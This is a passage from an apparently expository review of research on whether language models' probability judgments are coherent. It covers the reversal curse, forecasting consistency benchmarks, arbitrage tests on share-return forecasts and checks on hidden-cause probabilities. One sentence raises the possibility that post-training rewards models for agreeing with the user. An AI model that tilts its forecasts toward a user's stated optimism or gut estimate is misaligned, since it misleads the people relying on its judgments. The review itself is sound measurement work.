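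Some networks also failed more than 15% of the tests of transitivity. A network passed a test if its credence in "a before c" was at least the product of its credences in "a before b" and "b before c". Coherence does not require this, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge. Suppose three authors order the items abc, bca and cab. Two put a before b, two put b before c, and one puts a before c. The shares 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent, since they average consistent opinions, but they fail the test because 1/3 is less than 4/9. Violations of the multiplication rule are therefore better evidence of incoherence than failures of this test.

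*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an earlier experiment of the same kind, found that networks adopt the authors' vote share on each sentence separately. In the example, majorities put a before b, b before c, and c before a, so vote shares explain contradictory yes-or-no beliefs. They produce incoherent probabilities only if different sets of authors vote on different sentences, which could happen in the 2023 experiment because authors could leave objects out of their orderings.

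#### Training on self-written text

Betz and Richardson next had each network write texts that continued from its own strongest beliefs. They kept the texts the network rated most probable, mixed in some original text, hid symbols, and trained the network to fill the gaps. Over 300 rounds, the effect of sentence order shrank, violations of the multiplication rule became smaller, and transitivity failures became rarer.

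This training still rewarded only prediction, but the text came from a single author that spelled out the consequences of its views. Training on prediction alone can therefore make a model more coherent if the text is suitable. Human writing is less suitable because it comes from many authors who hold different views and leave most implications unstated.

The researchers also introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Networks that trained on this sentence alone came to accept it, but their other credences became badly incoherent. Networks that also continued to train on their own texts accepted it with little loss of coherence, and their credences moved part of the way towards those prescribed by Bayes' theorem. Betz and Richardson call the networks "at most, noisy Bayesian agents", and leave open whether the results carry over to natural language.

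### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that training a model on a sentence may not teach it even the same fact in reverse order. They continued training GPT-3 base models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order.

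When the description came before the name in training, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it succeeded 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. This held for models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and adding other facts in both orders did not help.

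Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in their context, so their failure to reverse trained facts comes from what they store during training. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the loss on "A is B" rewards predicting B from A but not A from B. For real people, they similarly found that base Llama models were much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity from the parent.

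*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so not every sentence should be reversible. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person.

Later work traces the failure to both the data and the training task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the failure persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared models with different training objectives and found that GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

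Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a next-token predictor would learn to reverse facts as a general rule. They trained a new model on about 20,000 artificial facts, nearly all of them in both directions, and held back the reverse of 200. Even after thousands of examples of reversal, the model got close to 0% of those 200 right. A model trained instead to restore hidden words got 99.5% of the 200 right.

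This is evidence against the hope that shared parameters will make a model coherent on unscored questions too. It is compatible with the rise in the BCC as models grow, because ordinary text probably links authors and literary tastes in both orders, so a larger model can learn both. Berglund and colleagues removed one order entirely from the training text, and larger models still did not learn it.

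### Predicting a run of coin tosses

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, studied how models learn from data in the context. Suppose a model sees the results of 50 tosses of a coin that may be biased. If the order of the tosses carries no information, a Bayesian who has seen these results gives heads the same chance on toss 60 as on toss 51. The model can generate tosses 51 to 59 itself and then predict toss 60. The generated tosses add no information about the coin, so the model's prediction for toss 60, averaged over many such runs, should equal its original prediction for toss 51, a requirement called the martingale property.

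The researchers tested the base models Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3, along with the post-trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models continued for 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models drifted. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the base models drifted within 50 draws. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) defends a weaker Bayesian account but acknowledges that current models do not make exact Bayesian predictions.

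Long runs of tosses are a severe test because a model with a 1% chance of losing track at each toss has a 22% chance of losing track within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100.

Drift alone also does not make a forecaster incoherent. A forecaster may give heads a 50% chance on toss 51 and a 60% chance on toss 60, and no bettor can make a sure profit from this, because the two tosses can land differently. The two forecasts contradict each other only if the forecaster also treats the tosses as interchangeable, so that "heads then tails" is exactly as probable as "tails then heads". Falck and colleagues therefore show that the models' predictions are inconsistent with the irrelevance of order in this task, not that they break the laws of probability.

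The drift may be temporary in some settings. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a post-trained Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

### Probabilities read from inside the network

A base model's internal credences might be more coherent than its text shows. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for such credences, mainly in 12 post-trained models. They estimated probabilities for pairs of statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P", then checked whether one distribution could fit each set. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the sets were exactly coherent, but most were close. The correction needed to make a set coherent was typically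 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words.

Dies and colleagues also measured how stable a model's beliefs remain when combined with other statements that the model does not reject. Base models showed the same broad differences in stability between subjects, and post-training usually made beliefs more stable. Unlike the BCC, stability had no consistent relationship with model size.

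The corrections may be small partly because the researchers trained the probes on statements labelled as true, false or neither. Accurate labels push the probes' estimates towards coherence whatever the network contains. The corrections were also smallest for cities, where the facts are most clear-cut, as one would expect if coherence were mainly a by-product of accuracy.

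## Consistency of forecasts about future events

People mostly get language model probabilities from chatbots, which have gone through post-training, and they often ask about future events. Researchers cannot score such a forecast for accuracy until the outcome is known, but they can immediately check whether it is coherent with the model's other forecasts.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for systems whose judgements people cannot verify directly, including chess programs stronger than any human. It also applied the checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One pair of questions was whether more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer will be. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation, which is a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

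| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes check compares two ways of calculating the probability that two events both happen. Its high failure rate is partly due to how violations are scored. A negation violation counts as strong if the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to a number that differs from 1 by more than 0.2. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two calculations, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong.

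Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times instead of rewording it and found that chance variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but violations between different wordings rose slightly, to 17.3%, and the Bayes results did not improve.

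### Ten checks on separate answers

Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into a larger benchmark with ten checks. They started from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that they generated from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. They then used GPT-4o to build sets of logically related questions from these. For example, it could take two questions and write a third about whether both events will happen and a fourth about whether at least one will.

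The researchers filtered the sets in two ways. A language model scored how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and the researchers kept the top 200 of 2,000 candidates for each check. This removed odd combinations, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic. For instance, half of the world's population living in Asia in 2050 does not strictly imply that Asia has three billion residents, because that also depends on the size of the world's population.

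Each forecaster answered every question separately, for 5,000 question sets in total, except o1-preview, which was expensive and got only 50 sets per check. A set failed if replacing the forecaster's probabilities with coherent ones would guarantee a gain of at least 0.01 in log score. This is roughly the gain when a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

The failure rates below are for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on questions from the forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency on a check and Brier score. A high correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

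| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | p(A and B) is possible given p(A) and p(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
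| Or | p(A or B) is possible given p(A) and p(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = the average of p(A given B) and p(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

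A model could pass the consequence check half the time by guessing, because its two probabilities only have to be in the right order. For the negation check, the two probabilities must sum to 1 within the tolerance, which is harder to achieve by chance. The failure rates therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of the checks by difficulty.

The conditional checks may track accuracy best because hedging does not satisfy them. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. This forecaster fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The guaranteed gain on that check is 0.07, seven times the threshold.

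Some of the correlation probably comes from general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the site and news questions. Inconsistency averaged over all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, though a second measure, which allows for statistical noise in the forecasts, reached 0.85 and 0.66. Each of these correlations is based on at most fourteen forecasters. The 0.92 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest of twenty correlations in the table.

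All of the checks can be run before the outcomes are known, so Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 question sets about events up to 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones.

### Repairing forecasts

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that wraps around a model. Given a question, the program writes a related one, such as its negation, and gets the model's forecasts for both. It then finds the nearest coherent pair of forecasts under log loss and returns the one for the original question.

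One round of this does not guarantee consistency, because the program pairs each question with a different one. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program then returns about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second. Running the program on its own output narrows the gap, but the cost multiplies with every round. Four rounds with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so the researchers tried only three checks, using GPT-4o-mini on the news questions.

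| | No repair | Negation repair | Paraphrase repair | Expected-evidence repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation failures | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase failures | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Expected-evidence failures | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| And failures | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Conditional failures | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved results on its own check but did not reliably improve them on the others. Four rounds of negation repair more than tripled the failures on the "and" check and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs improved the Brier score slightly, and the expected-evidence repair also reduced the average size of the violations on every check. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy overall.

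A worse Brier score after a repair doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, because the theorem guarantees a lower total penalty over all the questions in a set, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote, but a 50% chance to the candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast under the Brier score is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this change lowers the total expected penalty by 0.015, but it makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

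Such a repair moves both numbers because we can't tell from the numbers alone which one is wrong. The reasoning behind them might show this, so Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and revise each forecast. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table compares this reviser with simpler methods. In an exhaustive list, such as an event and its negation, exactly one outcome must happen. In a nested list, each event implies the next.

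| Method | Brier score | Violations on exhaustive lists | Violations on nested lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained reviser without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Without the reasoning, the reviser was almost as consistent but lost most of its gain in accuracy. Most of that gain therefore comes from working out which forecast to trust, rather than from coherence alone.

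Yuan and colleagues trained the reviser for accuracy, consistency and closeness to the original forecasts. When they dropped the consistency term, the Brier score improved just as much and violations on exhaustive lists still fell by 52%. A proper score can thus produce a fair amount of coherence without comparing any answers, at least when the related questions are in the context. The related questions may not be needed either, since violations fell by 58% in another version that was given only ten forecasts for a single question and trained to make them agree. Much of the gain in consistency may come from steadier forecasts.

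### Fourteen questions about one share

The checks used by Paleka and colleagues each compare at most four answers, so they can miss a contradiction that involves more than four. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by asking about every event in a small closed system. In each query, they show a model a share's last 60 daily returns, in standard deviations, without naming the company. The next day's return must fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These ranges combine into fourteen events, excluding the impossible and certain ones.

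The models gave a probability for each of fourteen events in a separate session, as if a different user had asked each question. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 combinations of a share and a date in late 2025, and calculated the arbitrage profit for each combination.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean of 0.199. Making a typical set of fourteen forecasts from Mistral Small 3.2 coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points.

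The earlier example of two adjoining ranges, which gave a bettor a profit of 0.0111 per unit of stake, comes from this experiment. Such a profit was unusual for GPT-OSS-120B. The bettor's average profit against this model was at least 0.01 on only six of the 100 share-dates.

The models' accuracy varied much less than their coherence. Their mean Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the arbitrage profits differed by a factor of almost a hundred. This is partly because the two measures have different scales. Perfectly coherent forecasts allow no arbitrage profit, but no forecaster can get near a Brier score of zero on tomorrow's share price. If returns followed a standard bell curve, even someone who knew the curve exactly would expect a score of about 0.205 on these fourteen events.

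Arbitrage profit separated the models better than Brier score did. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The geometry of the Brier score explains why a large incoherence can reduce accuracy so little. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the total penalty by at least the square of the arbitrage profit. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.04 over fourteen events, or 0.003 per event. For a profit of 0.0021, it is less than one millionth per event.

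The accuracy figures warrant some caution because, as Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge, several of the models may have learned from text written after the test dates, although GPT-OSS-120B came out before those dates. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information about the future leaks into such tests in many ways. The coherence figures are safer, since a model that had memorised the outcome and answered 0 or 1 accordingly would have a profit of zero.

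### Joint events, stray remarks and distant dates

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the queries to GPT-OSS-120B, which gives some evidence about more complicated and unusual questions.

#### Joint events

In one variant, the model saw two shares and also answered questions about both at once, such as whether share A would end up in the lowest range and share B in the highest. Adding these sixteen joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely because extra events give the bettor more to bet on and can never lower the profit.

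A further experiment therefore kept the number of events at eight, of which four were the ranges for share A and four were joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events combined one range for A with each of the four ranges for B, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different range for A, so its probability only had to be no higher than that range's. Profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and a similar experiment with two days instead of two shares gave a difference of 0.0021.

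The linked sets expose errors that the dispersed sets miss, because an exact sum is harder to satisfy than an upper limit, so a model can look coherent on loosely related questions even though its answers would fail a stricter test. The difference between the sets doesn't mean that the model answered the linked questions worse, since both kinds of set draw on the same joint events over the whole two-share experiment.

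#### Stray remarks

Other variants added a short note from the user. One said the user had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised incoherence significantly, some by a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one giving the user's gut estimate of around 70%.

The gut-feeling note is weaker evidence of incoherence than it appears. The same note accompanied every question, so the user put 70% on an event in one session and 70% on its negation in another. Suppose a model starts at 50% for each and moves a tenth of the way towards the user's figure. It answers 52% both times, and the two answers add up to 104%. A model can reasonably give some weight to each user's opinion, and here the total exceeds 100% because the users contradict one another. The same reasoning does not justify a response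 to the coffee or the battery, since neither provides any information about the share.

Relevant information could also make forecasts less coherent. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Providing a count of how many past returns fell in each range lowered it, but asking the model to do the counting itself and then apply its judgement raised it sharply.

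#### Distant dates

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the figure for the next day. The added complexity of the prompts might explain the increase. They were longer, with an instruction to assume that the company would still be listed and a clarification that the question concerned one day's return rather than the return over the whole period. Distance itself seems not to be the cause, since the mean profit was no higher at ten years than at two.

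### Separate sessions and shared ones

Incoherence nearly vanished when GPT-OSS-120B answered all fourteen questions in a single query, and the remainder was no larger than rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing events with weaker logical connections increased it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly reports that most models in *Prophet Arena*, another forecasting benchmark, showed excellent consistency on related outcomes of the same event.

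The model can evidently produce fourteen coherent probabilities when the questions share a session. To be coherent across separate sessions, it would have to arrive at the same underlying distribution fourteen times without access to its other answers. Users normally ask one question at a time, so coherence within a shared session does little to protect them from inconsistent forecasts. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also compares separate and joint questioning, as part of a wider test of Bayesian reasoning.

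Averaging repeated answers barely helped GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its contradictions were mostly stable differences between its answers to different questions, which more repetition would not remove.

Averaging helped much more for GPT-5.1 with web search. Yuan and colleagues found that the mean of ten forecasts had a squared negation error 76% lower than a single forecast. If the ten runs were independent, averaging would remove nine tenths of the squared error due to noise, so noise caused about 85% of the original error. For lists of three or more exclusive outcomes, the squared error fell by only 21%, so by the same reasoning noise caused about a quarter of it. The rest came from a systematic tendency to give such lists probabilities that do not add up to 1.

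The two studies are compatible because a forecaster that searches the web may find different articles each time, while GPT-OSS-120B always worked from the same 60 returns.

### Unusual queries and the training distribution

A remark about coffee before a question on standardised share returns is certainly unusual, but it is unclear whether it takes the query off-distribution, because none of these experiments measured how often such contexts occur in the training text.

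The comparison with the ordinary query doesn't settle the question either. Both versions are almost certainly new as exact strings, but both might be fairly familiar as types of question, since people chat about coffee and ask about shares. If the model's answers are less coherent with the remark added, the cause could be distraction, the remark's apparent relevance or the greater length of the prompt.

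An unknown outcome does not show that a question is off-distribution either. A question about a 2028 election may have an answer that no training text could contain, but forecasting sites have published many questions in the same form. Paleka and colleagues removed the strangest combinations, which makes their questions fairer but less informative about unfamiliar ones. To show that a query is off-distribution, researchers would have to search the training text or control it, as Berglund and colleagues did with their invented facts.

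### Post-training and reasoning

These tests also cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because all the models had been post-trained. Post-training might have made their forecasts more coherent, by rewarding correct answers to probability problems, or less coherent, by rewarding agreement with the user. The large effect of an optimistic remark would fit the second possibility, but a base model might react the same way, since people who write optimistically also tend to give optimistic forecasts. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that training on human ratings made models' confidence more useful without restoring coherence. They also found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

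Written reasoning also makes coherence harder to interpret. A model could count how many of the 60 returns fall in each range, add the right counts for each event and give fourteen coherent answers in separate sessions. Its coherence would then come from repeating the same calculation, and its credences beforehand could still be inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the gap between the best and worst models may reflect those settings as much as anything the models learned from predicting text.

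Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would help separate these influences. Both would have to answer the same sets of questions without written reasoning. Researchers would read their probabilities from the answer tokens, because a base model may not state a percentage when asked for one.

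## Logical, conditional and hidden-cause probabilities

A test on forecasts can show that two answers conflict, but usually not which one is wrong. Other questions allow a stricter test. Logic determines how the probabilities of "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B" must relate. If the prompt also describes a situation completely, the correct answer to every question about it follows from probability theory, so researchers can measure coherence and accuracy separately.

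### A human pattern of errors in early models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applies a test from psychology to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models gave probabilities for each event in 24 pairs and for combinations of the two events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and the rest were mostly about politics, economics and technology. Zhu and Griffiths added and subtracted the models' probabilities in eight ways that each give zero if the probabilities are coherent. The table shows three sums of this type.

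| Sum | Added terms minus subtracted terms | Result if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

When people take this test, sums of the first type average about zero, sums of the second type are too high, and sums of the third type are about twice as high as those of the second. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

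Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ for an event but can't read it off directly. The person instead draws N mental samples, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. If β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

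θ · N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B", the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the second sum in the table is 0.10 instead of zero. Each answer includes an extra 0.1, and these cancel only if the sum has as many subtracted terms as added ones.

The Sampler also predicts how much repeated answers vary. Their variance is θ(1 − θ) · N/(N + 2β)², which is largest when θ is 0.5. With the same N and β, the standard deviation is 0.14 for an event with θ = 0.5 and 0.08 for one with θ = 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths gave the models each prompt five times and found the predicted inverted U, with answers varying most near 50%.

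A model that always answers 50% passes a negation check, and so does one that moves its probabilities partway towards 50%. Underlying probabilities of 0.3 for a statement and 0.7 for its negation might become 0.34 and 0.66, which still sum to 1.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The results fit a rival theory equally well, in which people misread some of their samples at random. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Sampler because, under certain assumptions, next-word prediction can be written as Bayesian inference about θ. But the derivation treats the most likely answer as roughly equal to the average answer, and Goldstein's election example shows that the two can be far apart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so their errors may not come from next-word prediction.

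### Simple logic in newer models

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in the 2020 US election. They ran 553 sessions of 78 questions, and in each session they gave GPT-5 the demographic profile of a person who had answered the same questions. GPT-5 gave "A and B" a higher probability than A or B alone in 18.8% of cases, and gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of its parts in 18.7%. The human rates were 58.5% and 57.5%.

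GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state almost always summed to 100%, but this was an easy test. The model's context included its last seven answers, and each session began with the six questions about single states, so its answer for one candidate was always in the context when it was asked about the other.

Across sessions, the correlation between GPT-5's two kinds of error was 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both. The addition rule, the first sum in the table above, is a plausible candidate. Suppose a model gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and "A and B" 0.35, which is 0.05 higher than is possible. If it also follows the addition rule, it must give "A or B" 0.55, which is 0.05 lower than is possible, so the first error leads to the second.

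In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label X, they asked the model whether the label was X and whether it was not X, using separate requests so that no answer could influence another. They compared two ways of reading the model's probabilities.

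Qwen answered pairs of questions whose "yes" probabilities should sum to 1. When these were calculated from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", their sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was the more likely answer to both questions. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. The yes-and-no ratio, which Hofweber and colleagues propose as a model's credence, was therefore less coherent than the written probabilities.

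Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It missed by 0.064, about five times as much as random variation between repeated requests would produce. Jev was biased towards accepting statements about single labels, so the explanation for the 2024 models doesn't apply to it. Its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. If the Sampler's pull towards the middle were strong enough to produce that sum, it would also lower the average answer to "not X" from the required 0.67 to 0.62, but Jev's average was about 0.67.

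### Inferring a hidden cause

Suppose a newspaper reports that a textile plant will stay open. How much this report should count depends on whether the newspaper is careful, which readers can only infer from its record. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven frontier models give consistent probabilities in situations like this. The test uses the law of total probability, where z ranges over the possible hidden causes:

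P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z).

In one item, the newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful and a 0.742 chance of being careless. The chance that the plant closes is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for all five probabilities in separate contexts, then compared the model's direct answer for closure with the figure its other four answers implied.

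The hidden cause could also be a pump fault, which the model had to infer from an inspection log, or the truth of one part of a claim that several sources reported on. Some items gave every number, while others used words such as "usually". The names were invented so the models could not answer from memory. Each model received the same 1,590 prompts.

#### Noise and persistent incoherence

Potash measures the gap between the two figures, called the residual, in log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model directly answers 0.35 but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is 0.20. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

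A model can have a large residual because its answers are noisy or because its judgments conflict. To tell these causes apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest noise, which averaging could remove, while residuals of 0.3 in all three wordings would suggest a persistent contradiction.

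Averaging three wordings doesn't remove all the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average for a perfectly coherent model would still typically be off by 0.29. Potash therefore estimates the noise variance from the differences between wordings and subtracts a third of it from the mean squared average. The persistent residual is the square root of the result.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Mean error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
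|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their implied answers by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's contradictions were mostly noise. Gemini's tended to persist when the questions were reworded, so asking again would not remove them.

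The persistent residuals are estimated from only 83 cases and have wide margins of error. They are clearly above zero for DeepSeek, Gemini, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol's is much smaller. Grok's residual of 0.21 is compatible with no persistent incoherence.

#### Where the contradictions arise

No model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the newspaper and pump items that stated every number. On multi-step claims described in words, the residuals ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

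The models had more trouble when they had to combine several uncertain reports, and vague wording explains only part of their difficulty. Six of the seven had residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on pump faults described in words, whereas Haiku's residual was still 0.38 on multi-step claims that stated every number.

The 2024 models all showed the same pattern of errors, but these contradictions varied from item to item. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their implied answers, while Gemini's tended to be lower. A fixed correction, such as moving every answer away from 50%, would therefore help little.

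#### Residuals as a warning of error

Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this link is mechanical, because if the direct and implied answers are 0.5 apart, their distances from the truth must add up to at least 0.5. A user can therefore tell from a large residual that at least one of the answers is wrong, even without knowing the truth.

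A large residual does not show which answer to trust. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A small residual does not guarantee accuracy either. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean error was about four times its mean residual, although some of the error on the verbal items reflects different readings of words such as "usually".

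### Dutch books in separate chats and in one

Filbry and colleagues tested how much a shared context affects forecasts. They used ten sets of questions for each of three rules, which covered negations, rewordings and series of increasingly hard thresholds.

When each question had its own chat, the models' probabilities broke the rules in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. When the questions followed one another in a single chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google.

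These rates treat any deviation as a violation, however small, so answers of 50% and 51% to two wordings count as much as Gemini's 35% and 88%. One supposedly equivalent pair is also doubtful. The first question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. An older Qwen model answered 70% and 60%, which is coherent if a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

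Still, violations fall substantially within one chat, as they did when GPT-OSS-120B answered its fourteen questions together. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a common representation that lasts across chats.

### Updating on evidence, with and without reasoning

Imran and colleagues found that larger base models update on evidence more consistently with Bayes' theorem than smaller ones. Filbry and colleagues used two tasks to test post-trained models on longer sequences of evidence.

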